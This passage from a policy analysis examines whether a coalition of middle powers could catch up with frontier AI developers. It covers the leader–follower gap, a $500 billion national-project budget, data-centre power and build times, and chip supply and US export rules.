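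Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the follower's best option. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 using about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens, far less than pretraining uses. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, so a narrow skill apparently transfers much more easily than broad knowledge.

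Overall, Epoch AI judges that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. It expects a developer with a tenth of the compute to fall short of the frontier, though it doesn't rule out an exception after a breakthrough as large as reasoning. MIRI's estimate of *a* deliberately includes distilled models, so using 60 in the formula already accounts for distillation, and adding Epoch's saving would count it twice.

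Leading labs can restrict distillation by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. A state that relied on distillation would depend on the suppliers it wanted to become independent of. It would also need its own reinforcement learning, since imitating answers doesn't replace the trial and error through which models learn to reason in new settings.

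Because breakthroughs come irregularly, the gap probably doesn't change as smoothly as the formulas suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others work out how it did so. They find that in each new era, open-weight models have taken about half as long as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. But the frontier had moved past that model each time by the time they matched it, and three eras are little evidence for a trend.

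### Why the gap might close without extra spending

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a follower with a fixed budget will eventually come close to the leaders. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year). The measure of ability is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. It depends on effective compute C as follows:

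L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can get below the floor of 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of what remains above the floor, so the leader's improvements keep shrinking. The follower approaches the same floor more slowly, and in the long run the difference between leader and follower disappears.

In the short run, however, the gap in loss grows. With these values, it peaks 3.3 years after the follower's budget was last enough for a frontier model, whatever the size of the budget. A fixed budget of a tenth of the leader's present spending would last have been enough 1.8 years ago, so the gap would keep widening for another year and a half, and after five years it would still be about 85% of today's. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the peak comes after about ten years. So even if the theory is right about the long run, it gives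 a government little reason to expect convergence within two to five years.

Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their model covers every kind of training. It describes systems that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, whereas reinforcement learning can teach skills that the text doesn't contain. In their data, the best models sold below a fixed price have been closing in on the overall leaders, but for the best models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap looks constant or growing.

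*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, shows that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. It proves that the gap between a faster-growing and a slower-growing developer always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On most measures without a limit the gap persists, unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

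The gap between two models can close on one measure and widen on another, as an invented example shows. Suppose the leader's model makes an error in 0.5% of steps and the follower's in 1%, and that any error spoils the task. They succeed at a ten-step task 95% and 90% of the time, and the longest tasks they complete half the time have about 138 and 69 steps. Now suppose shared progress cuts both error rates tenfold. Their success rates on the ten-step task rise to 99.5% and 99.0%, a difference few users would notice. But the longest tasks they complete half the time now have about 1,390 and 690 steps. The leader's are still twice as long, and the gap has grown from about 70 steps to about 700.

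The Epoch Capabilities Index has no upper limit, and scores on it rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. If a follower's compute stays a constant fraction of the leader's, the gap between their scores should therefore stay roughly constant.

A state that mainly wants to translate documents or answer citizens' questions can expect the remaining gap to stop mattering, but not if it wants agents that work alone for weeks. The gap is even less likely to stop mattering in cyber defence, because the result depends on how the state's model compares with the attacker's rather than on a fixed standard.

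### Why the leaders might pull further ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the same falling costs but put more weight on the leaders' response. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. More people can therefore afford a given level of performance each year, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvements also let everyone get more from a given budget, which it calls the performance effect. A large investor can use the performance effect to reach abilities that nobody has had before, while smaller ones are still reproducing the last set.

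If budgets stayed constant and everyone had the same methods, the leaders would keep their advantage until performance reached a ceiling. In practice, their advantage widens because they have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders also design their own chips, which probably lowers their costs.

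Pilz and colleagues accept that followers would catch up on abilities that have a ceiling, and Fogelson and colleagues accept that frontier models may pull ahead for a substantial period. The two groups disagree about how many of the abilities that matter have a ceiling, and no formula can settle that. Both theories suggest that, over two to five years, a follower with a fixed budget would fall further behind on the measures governments care about most.

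### Leaders that use AI to do research

Pilz and colleagues noted in a footnote that leaders might use their own models as automated researchers and so improve even faster. This is now happening. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

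Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. METR's assessment rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), but it mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

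Epoch AI's *AI software progress* provides some further evidence. It reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But not every recent jump came from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, and METR also thinks other factors influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

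The important question for a follower is how much of this speed-up it can share. It can rent the leaders' released models for its own research, as long as it has access. But the leaders get each model earlier, keep stronger ones unreleased, and have more compute to run them on. They also guard what they learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

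Suppose a follower is 10 points behind the leader on the index and both gain 14 points a year, the recent trend at the frontier. The follower needs about nine months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader's pace doubles and the follower's doesn't change, the gap after three years is 52 points, which would take the follower 3.7 years to cover. If the follower gets half of the speed-up, the gap is 31 points and takes about a year and a half to cover. Even the milder case is worse than anything in the first table for a tenfold gap with growing compute.

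The speed-up could also compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The gap would then open before a state could finish a large data centre. Epoch AI was more doubtful in February 2026 because better methods may only help when developers also train larger models, in which case a shortage of compute would hold automated researchers back. METR later found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. That weakens Epoch AI's objection but doesn't show that the speed-up will compound.

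### If the leaders slowed down

A deliberate slowdown by the leader would help a follower catch up more than most national budgets could. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. If the leader in the second formula doubled its compute every year instead of tripling it, a follower starting ten times behind would need to grow its compute 80-fold over three years to catch up, instead of 270-fold. If the leader's compute didn't grow at all, the follower would need only tenfold growth.

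A brief pause would narrow the gap much less, because it shortens a steady follower's lag by no more than the length of the pause. A six-week delay would take at most six weeks off an eight-month lag. It might take off nothing if the leaders continued their experiments and trained a better model afterwards. If they only stopped releasing models, the gap would look smaller to outsiders while the companies kept improving their models internally.

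A real slowdown would also reduce *a*, because followers would have fewer new methods to copy and no stronger models to distil. If much of algorithmic progress comes from scaling up, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, it would slow for everyone once training runs stopped growing. With a tenfold gap and constant compute, if *a* fell from 10 to 3, the follower would take about two years to reach the frozen frontier instead of one.

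The form of the slowdown would also matter. If governments agreed on a limit for training compute, they would probably apply it to national laboratories too. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a limit would have to keep falling as methods improved, or developers could build dangerous models below it. A voluntary slowdown would leave a state free to continue, but it might not last. Leading developers risk little by waiting while nobody is close behind them, but a well-funded national project that was closing the gap would give them a reason to speed up again.

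## Cost estimates for a national project, including its power supply

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay written in the days after Washington cut off access to Fable 5, contains the most detailed public budget for reaching the frontier from outside the United States and China. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. He budgets for a coalition because he doesn't think any single government could pay that or withstand American pressure alone. The European Union, Canada and Australia would start it, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join if their relations with Washington got worse. Leicht is not a specialist in chips or data centres and warns that his figures for them "might be off by a lot", but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

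### Leicht's $500 billion, item by item

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Holding political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Grid upgrades and power generation | $10 billion |
| Energy running costs | $3 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
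| **Sum** | **$486–511 billion** |

The items add up to the headline figure, but the staff budget contains an error. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which over four years comes to only $3–5 billion. Correcting this lowers the total by about 1%. The rest of the staff budget covers about seven founders, 3,000 technical staff, and compensation for the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving their current employers.

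Chips and data centres make up well over half the budget. Leicht assumes the project needs about as much compute as one leading American developer had on order in mid-2026, since it would serve fewer customers but perhaps do more research. He estimates that this would take at least 3 million chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100 generation, and that they would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts (GW). The price comes to $92,000–100,000 per chip, including its share of the building, cooling and networking. Leicht deliberately set this above what the big American companies pay, because the coalition would be an inexperienced builder in a crowded market.

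The power figure is consistent with power use at an existing data centre. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie study of where to build data centres (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Blackwell chips on a little over 200 megawatts (MW) at the end of 2025. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, or 6 GW for 3 million chips.

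A Blackwell chip does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, so the full fleet would be about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But if OpenAI's compute triples every year, it will pass 7.5 million in spring 2027, about three years before a project launched in mid-2026 would receive its last chips. Leicht expects the American developers to keep adding compute, so he treats 3 million chips as a minimum.

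Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that operators replace a data centre's chips every four years, and cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of building one. At Leicht's prices, a coalition would therefore need another $55–60 billion a year after the first four years to keep its fleet up to date, without expanding it.

Some of the smaller items look too low, but correcting them would not change the total much. The $3 billion for energy covers about one year's electricity for 5.5 GW at $62 per megawatt-hour, a low price by European standards. Tripling that $3 billion would add just over 1% to the budget.

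The rental budget matters more because it determines what the researchers can do in the first years. Leicht mentions that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one of xAI's clusters. At that price, $25 billion would last 20 months. He would also have the project take over government supercomputers, but these wouldn't add much. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 79,000 H100-equivalents for the known AI clusters of all the G7 countries except the United States in October 2025, less than 5% of OpenAI's compute two months later. Leicht's hope that the project would soon have more research compute than a leading American laboratory therefore depends almost entirely on the rental market.

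The $3 billion for AI agents would buy 18 months of access to American coding agents. Agents already do much of the programming at the leading companies, and a new laboratory would have none of its own until it had trained a good enough model. American suppliers could refuse to sell access, or the US government could forbid them to sell it.

Political support, at $80 billion, is the second-largest item and the hardest to check. The money would lower electricity bills for households and industry, fund regions that host data centres, and compensate people who lose out because of the project. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes" and gives no calculation for the figure. Without this item, the project would cost $406–431 billion.

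### How soon, and how likely

Leicht expects the project to produce its first model within months of the first clusters starting up, and expects that model to be a few months behind the frontier. If things go well, he thinks the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after the project launches. He doesn't derive either figure. The coalition would buy its chips over four years, so it would have to reach the frontier with much less than the full fleet.

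He also doubts that governments will try. "In the real world, none of this will happen", he writes, because it would mean asking cautious finance ministries to stake their credibility on a speculative technology. In an interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, on 19 June 2026, Leicht said that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. He also said that by the time governments had agreed to $600 billion, the project would need about $1 trillion, because chips would be scarcer, the leaders further ahead and the US government more alert to the threat. By that estimate, which is also a guess, the cost had reached about $600 billion by December 2026.

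### What the leader could do with the same kind of money

The United States could respond with a national project of its own. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates what the country could achieve by spending the same share of GDP on AI as it spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's budget peaked at 0.8% of GDP during the Apollo programme, equivalent to $244 billion a year.

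Their calculation starts from the H100, which delivered about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar of its price. They assume three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80% going to hardware and each year's chips delivering 30% more operations per second per dollar than the previous year's. The project uses all its chips for a single 100-day training run. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the chips' peak speed, and they reach 40% of that peak. The run would total 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

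Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's US sales, which gave them 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their overall estimate is a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of Grok 4. Leicht's fleet, complete in 2030, would have just over a quarter of the compute that this American project would have had more than two years earlier.

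The US government wouldn't need to buy extra chips at first. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the compute American companies already own would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. A follower that had a tenth of the leader's compute before the pooling would then have a fortieth to a fiftieth. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year and both sides triple their compute annually, the follower's lag would grow from about eight months to about thirteen.

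Berg and Ho don't predict a national project, and merging rival companies' operations would be disruptive. But a foreign coalition that was visibly catching up would strengthen the case for one. Leicht's plan relies partly on Americans not taking the coalition seriously until its chips are running.

American technology companies' spending has passed the Apollo benchmark without a national project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest technology companies' spending on compute clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts total capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion, though not all of it is for AI. Leicht's four-year budget would cover less than nine months of that spending.

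The sum isn't exceptional even for a single venture. CEPS's *Stargate and the fight for AI supremacy* (2025) describes a data-centre programme led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, announced in January 2025 with the same target of $500 billion over four years. The announcement gives an idea of how much the leading companies consider it normal to plan for, though the money may not all be spent.

### What it would mean for public budgets

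Leicht's budget comes to about $125 billion a year. The table compares this budget and the Apollo-scale programme in Berg and Ho's model with approximate 2025 GDP figures.

| | GDP | Leicht, $125 billion a year | Berg and Ho, $244 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5.0 trillion | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| United Kingdom | $4.0 trillion | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| France | $3.4 trillion | 3.7% | 7.2% |
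| Canada | $2.3 trillion | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| EU, Canada and Australia together | $25 trillion | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The coalition's effort would last four years and be a little larger relative to GDP than the Manhattan Project was at its peak. Acting alone, Germany would have to spend more than the 2% of GDP that NATO long asked its members to spend on defence, and Canada or South Korea would have to spend at a level that governments normally accept only in wartime.

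European governments have raised comparable sums before. In 2022, Germany set aside €200 billion to shield households and companies from high energy prices, and in 2025 it created a €500 billion infrastructure fund to be spent over twelve years. The EU's pandemic recovery programme came to about €800 billion. Leicht cites German debt packages and the Covid and energy crises as evidence that the money exists.

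These precedents show that governments can borrow enough, but in those cases voters could see what the money was for, and most of it stayed in Europe. Leicht's plan would spend nearly half its budget on computing equipment, mostly of American design. Like the governments behind Airbus, the coalition would own a company that might one day be worth a great deal, but it would bear nearly all the early risk.

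The EU would also struggle to raise the money jointly. Brookings points out that changes to the EU's long-term budget and sources of revenue need the agreement of every member state, and that opponents would probably challenge new joint borrowing in court. It estimates that the available European and national funding instruments could provide tens of billions of dollars. Brookings proposes a more modest project that would focus on AI for industry and critical infrastructure rather than try to match the leaders in every area, but it concludes that even this would need several hundred billion dollars over several years.

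### How much power the chips would draw

Berg and Ho concluded that electricity would not hold back an American project for some time. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, less than the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that the United States planned to add in 2027. But their calculation multiplies the chips' power draw by 40%, the same percentage they use for how much of their peak speed the chips reach in training. A chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws most of its rated power, because moving data between chips also takes electricity.

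Without that assumption, the requirement rises to about 18 GW. The Abilene figures support the higher number. They imply 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which would be nearly 22 GW for the whole project, or somewhat less with newer, more efficient chips.

A single 18 GW site would be very hard to supply with power. Berg and Ho calculated that expanding the planned Abilene site to 7.4 GW would take around 2% of Texas's generating capacity, but expanding it to 18 GW would take nearly 10%. The US government would probably have to spread the chips over several sites or accept a smaller training run, so electricity would slow an American crash programme more than their analysis suggests.

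A coalition would have less trouble finding 5 to 6 GW, even though 5 GW is more than London uses on average. Leicht would divide the demand among places with spare or fast-growing supply, including Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, France with its nuclear fleet, and parts of Germany where heavy industry has closed. His figure of $10 billion for grids and generation is also reasonable at ordinary prices, since Berg and Ho estimate that the gas plants for their project would cost about $8 billion. Slow grid connections are the bigger problem.

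### Why delay costs more than electricity

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries. Their model adds up construction, chips, power, taxes and revenue over twelve years, and discounts future income at about 6% a year. An American site is worth about $10 billion in the model. Opening a year late reduces that value by about $550 million, doubling the electricity price by $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks by $338 million. Running costs matter so little because chips and servers dominate the budget and cost about the same everywhere.

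At Leicht's scale, a year's delay would cost around $30 billion by this measure. Most of that is lost income from renting out chips, which a research project might not seek, and the model depends on an uncertain starting price of $10 an hour per chip. The growth of frontier training runs would be a bigger problem for a national project, because at the recent rate they would be about eleven times larger after a delay of 18 months. A government that wants to reach the frontier should therefore choose the site it can open soonest, even if the electricity there is expensive.

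Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimated how long a typical large project takes from approval to its first running chips:

| Country | Months to first operation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | The state can tell utilities to put AI sites first, but the estimate leaves out the effects of the war with Iran |
| United States | 24 | About 18 months with on-site power, 30 with a grid connection |
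| United Kingdom | 34 | Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere |
| South Korea | 40 | More than half of recent power upgrades have run late, one major line by eight years |
| Germany | 42 | One of the most congested grids in Europe |

The estimates for most of the other countries in the study, including Australia, Canada, Finland and France, are between two and three years. Estimates outside the United States are much less certain because the researchers had fewer projects to compare and relied more on their own judgement.

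The estimates leave out early planning and land permits, and a site needs about another year after it starts operating to reach full capacity. A typical German data centre approved on the day the project launched would reach full capacity four and a half years later, six months after Leicht's budget ran out. Among the ten countries, only the UAE and the United States typically get a site operating within two years, and neither would be in the coalition. Unless the coalition's members built much faster than usual, any frontier model they produced in the project's first two years would have to be trained on rented chips.

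Some projects go much faster. The Abilene site had power for its first 147 MW after thirteen months. In Indiana, Amazon and Anthropic had nearly 500 MW running within eighteen months, helped by authorities that handled construction and air-quality permits at the same time. Leicht cites Germany's gas terminals, built within ten months in 2022, as proof that a European government can move quickly in an emergency. At the other extreme, the American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to starting up a 100 MW site.

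A government can speed up its own permits more easily than equipment deliveries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report average waits of more than two years for large transformers in North America, and two to three years or more for large gas turbines. GE Vernova, a major turbine maker, says it has sold out through 2028. Smaller gas engines and turbines arrive sooner and can power a site until the grid connection is ready, but they cost more to run and work best for sites of a few hundred megawatts.

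A project could also get connected sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centres if these cut their demand 1% of the time. A training cluster is well suited to this because it can save its progress and pause, which a service with waiting customers can't do.

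### Sharing the bill

The economic case for a coalition is that its members can split the cost of training a model, which is the same whether one country uses the model or twenty do. The cost of running the model, known as inference, grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI blog that summarises the case made by Abecassis and colleagues, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. The post represents its authors' views and isn't OECD policy.

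The comparison holds if the frontier stays fixed. To keep up with a moving frontier, a country would have to pay for a new model every few months. Pooling would reduce its share of the cost, but the spending would have to continue.

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, think that Europe and its partners could probably produce frontier models within a few years by combining existing and planned compute. They accept that keeping up would take much more investment. They project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, less than a tenth of Leicht's compute budget. Much of the difference arises because Leicht's budget also covers compute for experiments, internal agents and several generations of models.

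Their figures also assume that the cost of a leading run grows 2.4-fold a year. With the same starting cost and the 3.5-fold rate that Epoch AI now reports, a single run would cost about $20 billion in 2028. Their supply estimate is also out of date. They expected five European "gigafactories", with more than 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027, but according to Brookings, the European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026. Even if all five existed, they would supply about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan.

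Sharing costs with allies creates problems, as the F-35 fighter programme illustrates. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests the programme as a model for a joint AI project led by the United States. Allies joined in tiers, and those that paid more received more technology and earlier deliveries. Belfield compares the programme's initial cost of $400 billion with that of a cluster big enough for a 10²⁹ FLOP run, and notes that it became notorious for delays and overspending. He rates an allied project as less feasible than a private or purely national one, even if the United States led it.

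A coalition without the United States would also have to stop its members from leaving. Leicht expects Washington to offer individual governments better access or large data-centre investments if they withdraw. He would have every member hand over most of its contribution at the start, with no right to take it back. Abecassis and colleagues prefer a looser arrangement in which members contribute money, compute, data or staff and receive rights in proportion. More governments might join such an arrangement, but they would also find it easier to leave.

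### Is a smaller project worth having?

Leicht opposes public funding for a fast follower, a project with less than his full budget that would trail the frontier, although he would welcome private ones. If the United States withholds its best models, he argues, a follower can't copy or distil them, and being second won't protect a country from states with much stronger AI. If the models stay available, buying access is cheaper than building an inferior version at home.

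This argument does not account for access becoming unreliable without disappearing, as happened in June 2026, when customers lost two models for nineteen days. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on middle powers and AI models, proposes national models for this situation. They would stay below the frontier and give a country a backup that always works when foreign services fail, while access to American models remained the priority. A country could instead use an open-weight model made elsewhere, which is cheaper, but this works only while developers keep publishing good ones.

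In the interview, Leicht added that a follower working independently would spend almost as much as a leader and still be four months slower. That is probably too pessimistic. If both sides triple their compute each year, and the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, staying four months behind takes about a third of the leader's compute. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, perhaps because the leaders keep more of their methods secret, it takes about half. These figures leave out construction time and assume that the follower's staff are as good as the leader's.

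Matching today's best model and stopping there would cost even less. A training run the size of Grok 4's cost roughly $700 million in mid-2025. If costs have since grown 3.5-fold a year, a frontier run in December 2026 costs about $4 billion. Final training runs took between 10% and 23% of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. At those shares, compute for the whole effort would cost about $18–42 billion, excluding staff. This estimate is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the latest runs are. Still, it suggests that matching a fixed target would cost tens of billions of dollars, compared with Leicht's hundreds of billions for trying to reach a frontier that keeps moving.

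A coalition that started with a project of that size would also learn how well its new laboratory used compute before ordering 3 million chips. Abecassis and colleagues similarly write that the investment "is not all-or-nothing". Even a project that fell short would leave behind trained people, data and infrastructure. Leicht counters that a coalition that waits for results will face a higher price and a more hostile US government. This is a serious objection if the goal is parity.

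guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht from June 2026, suggests a cheaper first step. The same governments would pool their control over things the American AI industry needs, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips, and bargain for guaranteed access to frontier models. If that failed, they could use the alliance for the $500 billion project. guywj admits that the Netherlands has gained little real leverage from its lithography monopoly so far, because the United States can retaliate in defence, finance and trade. But Leicht's plan relies on the same threat to keep Nvidia's chips coming, so a coalition too weak to bargain for access would probably be too weak to protect its own project.

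Most existing government programmes are far smaller than any of these options. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 21 national projects that were training models below the frontier from scratch in June 2026. Britain's Sovereign AI fund has £500 million. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) describes the fund as a way to concentrate money where the country can win, without trying to outspend larger economies. The fund invests £1 million to £10 million at a time, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*. Investments of that size may help young companies grow, but the entire fund would pay for less than a fifth of one frontier training run.

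## Supply studies of chips and memory

Leicht's plan depends on somebody selling the coalition 3 million AI chips. Only a few companies make the parts for such chips, and in 2026 their customers want more than they can produce. The US government also decides which countries need a licence to buy the chips. A state that can't buy enough could try to make its own, as China has done with great effort since the United States restricted its purchases in 2022.

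### How an AI chip comes together

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model's parameters and deliver them fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. Both rest on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with thousands of tiny wires that carry data between them.

Nvidia designs its chips but has no factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the logic dies by projecting circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make patterns fairly close to that size by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and causes more errors.

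Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area. In a study of the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI reports that TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million.

Making the dies larger would also add transistors, but defects land on a wafer at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that a process on which 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work would produce only 12% working dies at 800 mm², which is close to the largest size a machine can print.

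| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Other factory equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron and DISCO (Japan) |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) |

No country controls the whole chip supply chain, but the United States has the most power to block sales. Its export rules cover Nvidia's designs and chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. A state that designed its own chip and ordered it from TSMC would still be subject to those rules, and it would compete with Nvidia for the same wafers, memory and packaging.

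### Three million chips out of Nvidia's output

Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The table compares that output with Leicht's 3 million chips, or about 7.5 million H100-equivalents.

| | All 3 million in one year | 750,000 a year for four years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Nvidia's 2026 chips | 51% | 13% |
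| Share of Nvidia's 2026 compute | 33% | 8% |
| Share of the world's 2026 HBM | 26% | 7% |

The share of compute is smaller than the share of chips because Nvidia's 2026 output includes Rubin chips, which are much faster than Blackwells. The last row is based on Epoch AI's assumption that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM, and on a further assumption that the coalition's chips have as much memory as Nvidia's average chip.

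Buying Leicht's fleet over four years would be a large but feasible order, and it would get easier to fill as Nvidia's production grows. A quarter of the fleet would be about 2% of the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. But Leicht hopes for a frontier model within about two years. To have half the fleet after one year, the coalition would need a quarter of the chips Nvidia makes in 2026, and other customers have already ordered most of that year's chips.

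The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that TSMC and the big memory makers have far more orders for logic wafers, HBM and packaging than they can fill in 2026, and that some customers are offering twice the normal price. The institute uses this to argue against producing chips for China, because almost all the capacity would otherwise serve American customers. An order from Europe or Canada would displace the same customers.

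The shortage would delay the coalition more than it would raise its costs. A B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, costs about $40,000 and carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, a low price that Epoch AI uses for smuggled memory, the HBM costs about $4,300. Paying twice that for the memory in 3 million chips would add $13 billion, less than 5% of Leicht's budget for chips and data centres. But if the memory makers have nothing left to sell, a higher bid only helps when they take memory from another customer. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is considering much less memory for its next flagship chip, the Rubin Ultra, than it first planned.

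New restrictions on Nvidia's sales in Asia could free some supply. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that US rules issued in November 2026 could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. At $40,000 per chip, that revenue would represent 1.1 to 1.6 million chips, or fewer if some of it comes from networking equipment. But Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects a backlog of orders for newer chips to make up for the lost sales, so a new buyer would have to wait behind those customers or outbid them.

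### Who needs an American licence

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, took effect on 19 November. It formally rescinds the January 2025 rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Sales to most allies, including the EU, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, therefore need no licence as long as the chips don't serve Chinese companies.

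The rules are stricter elsewhere. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores licence requirements for three groups of countries that US export law treats as risky. One group includes Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates was the fastest place to build in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' study. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on to China.

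In those five countries, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, while a national project there needs one.

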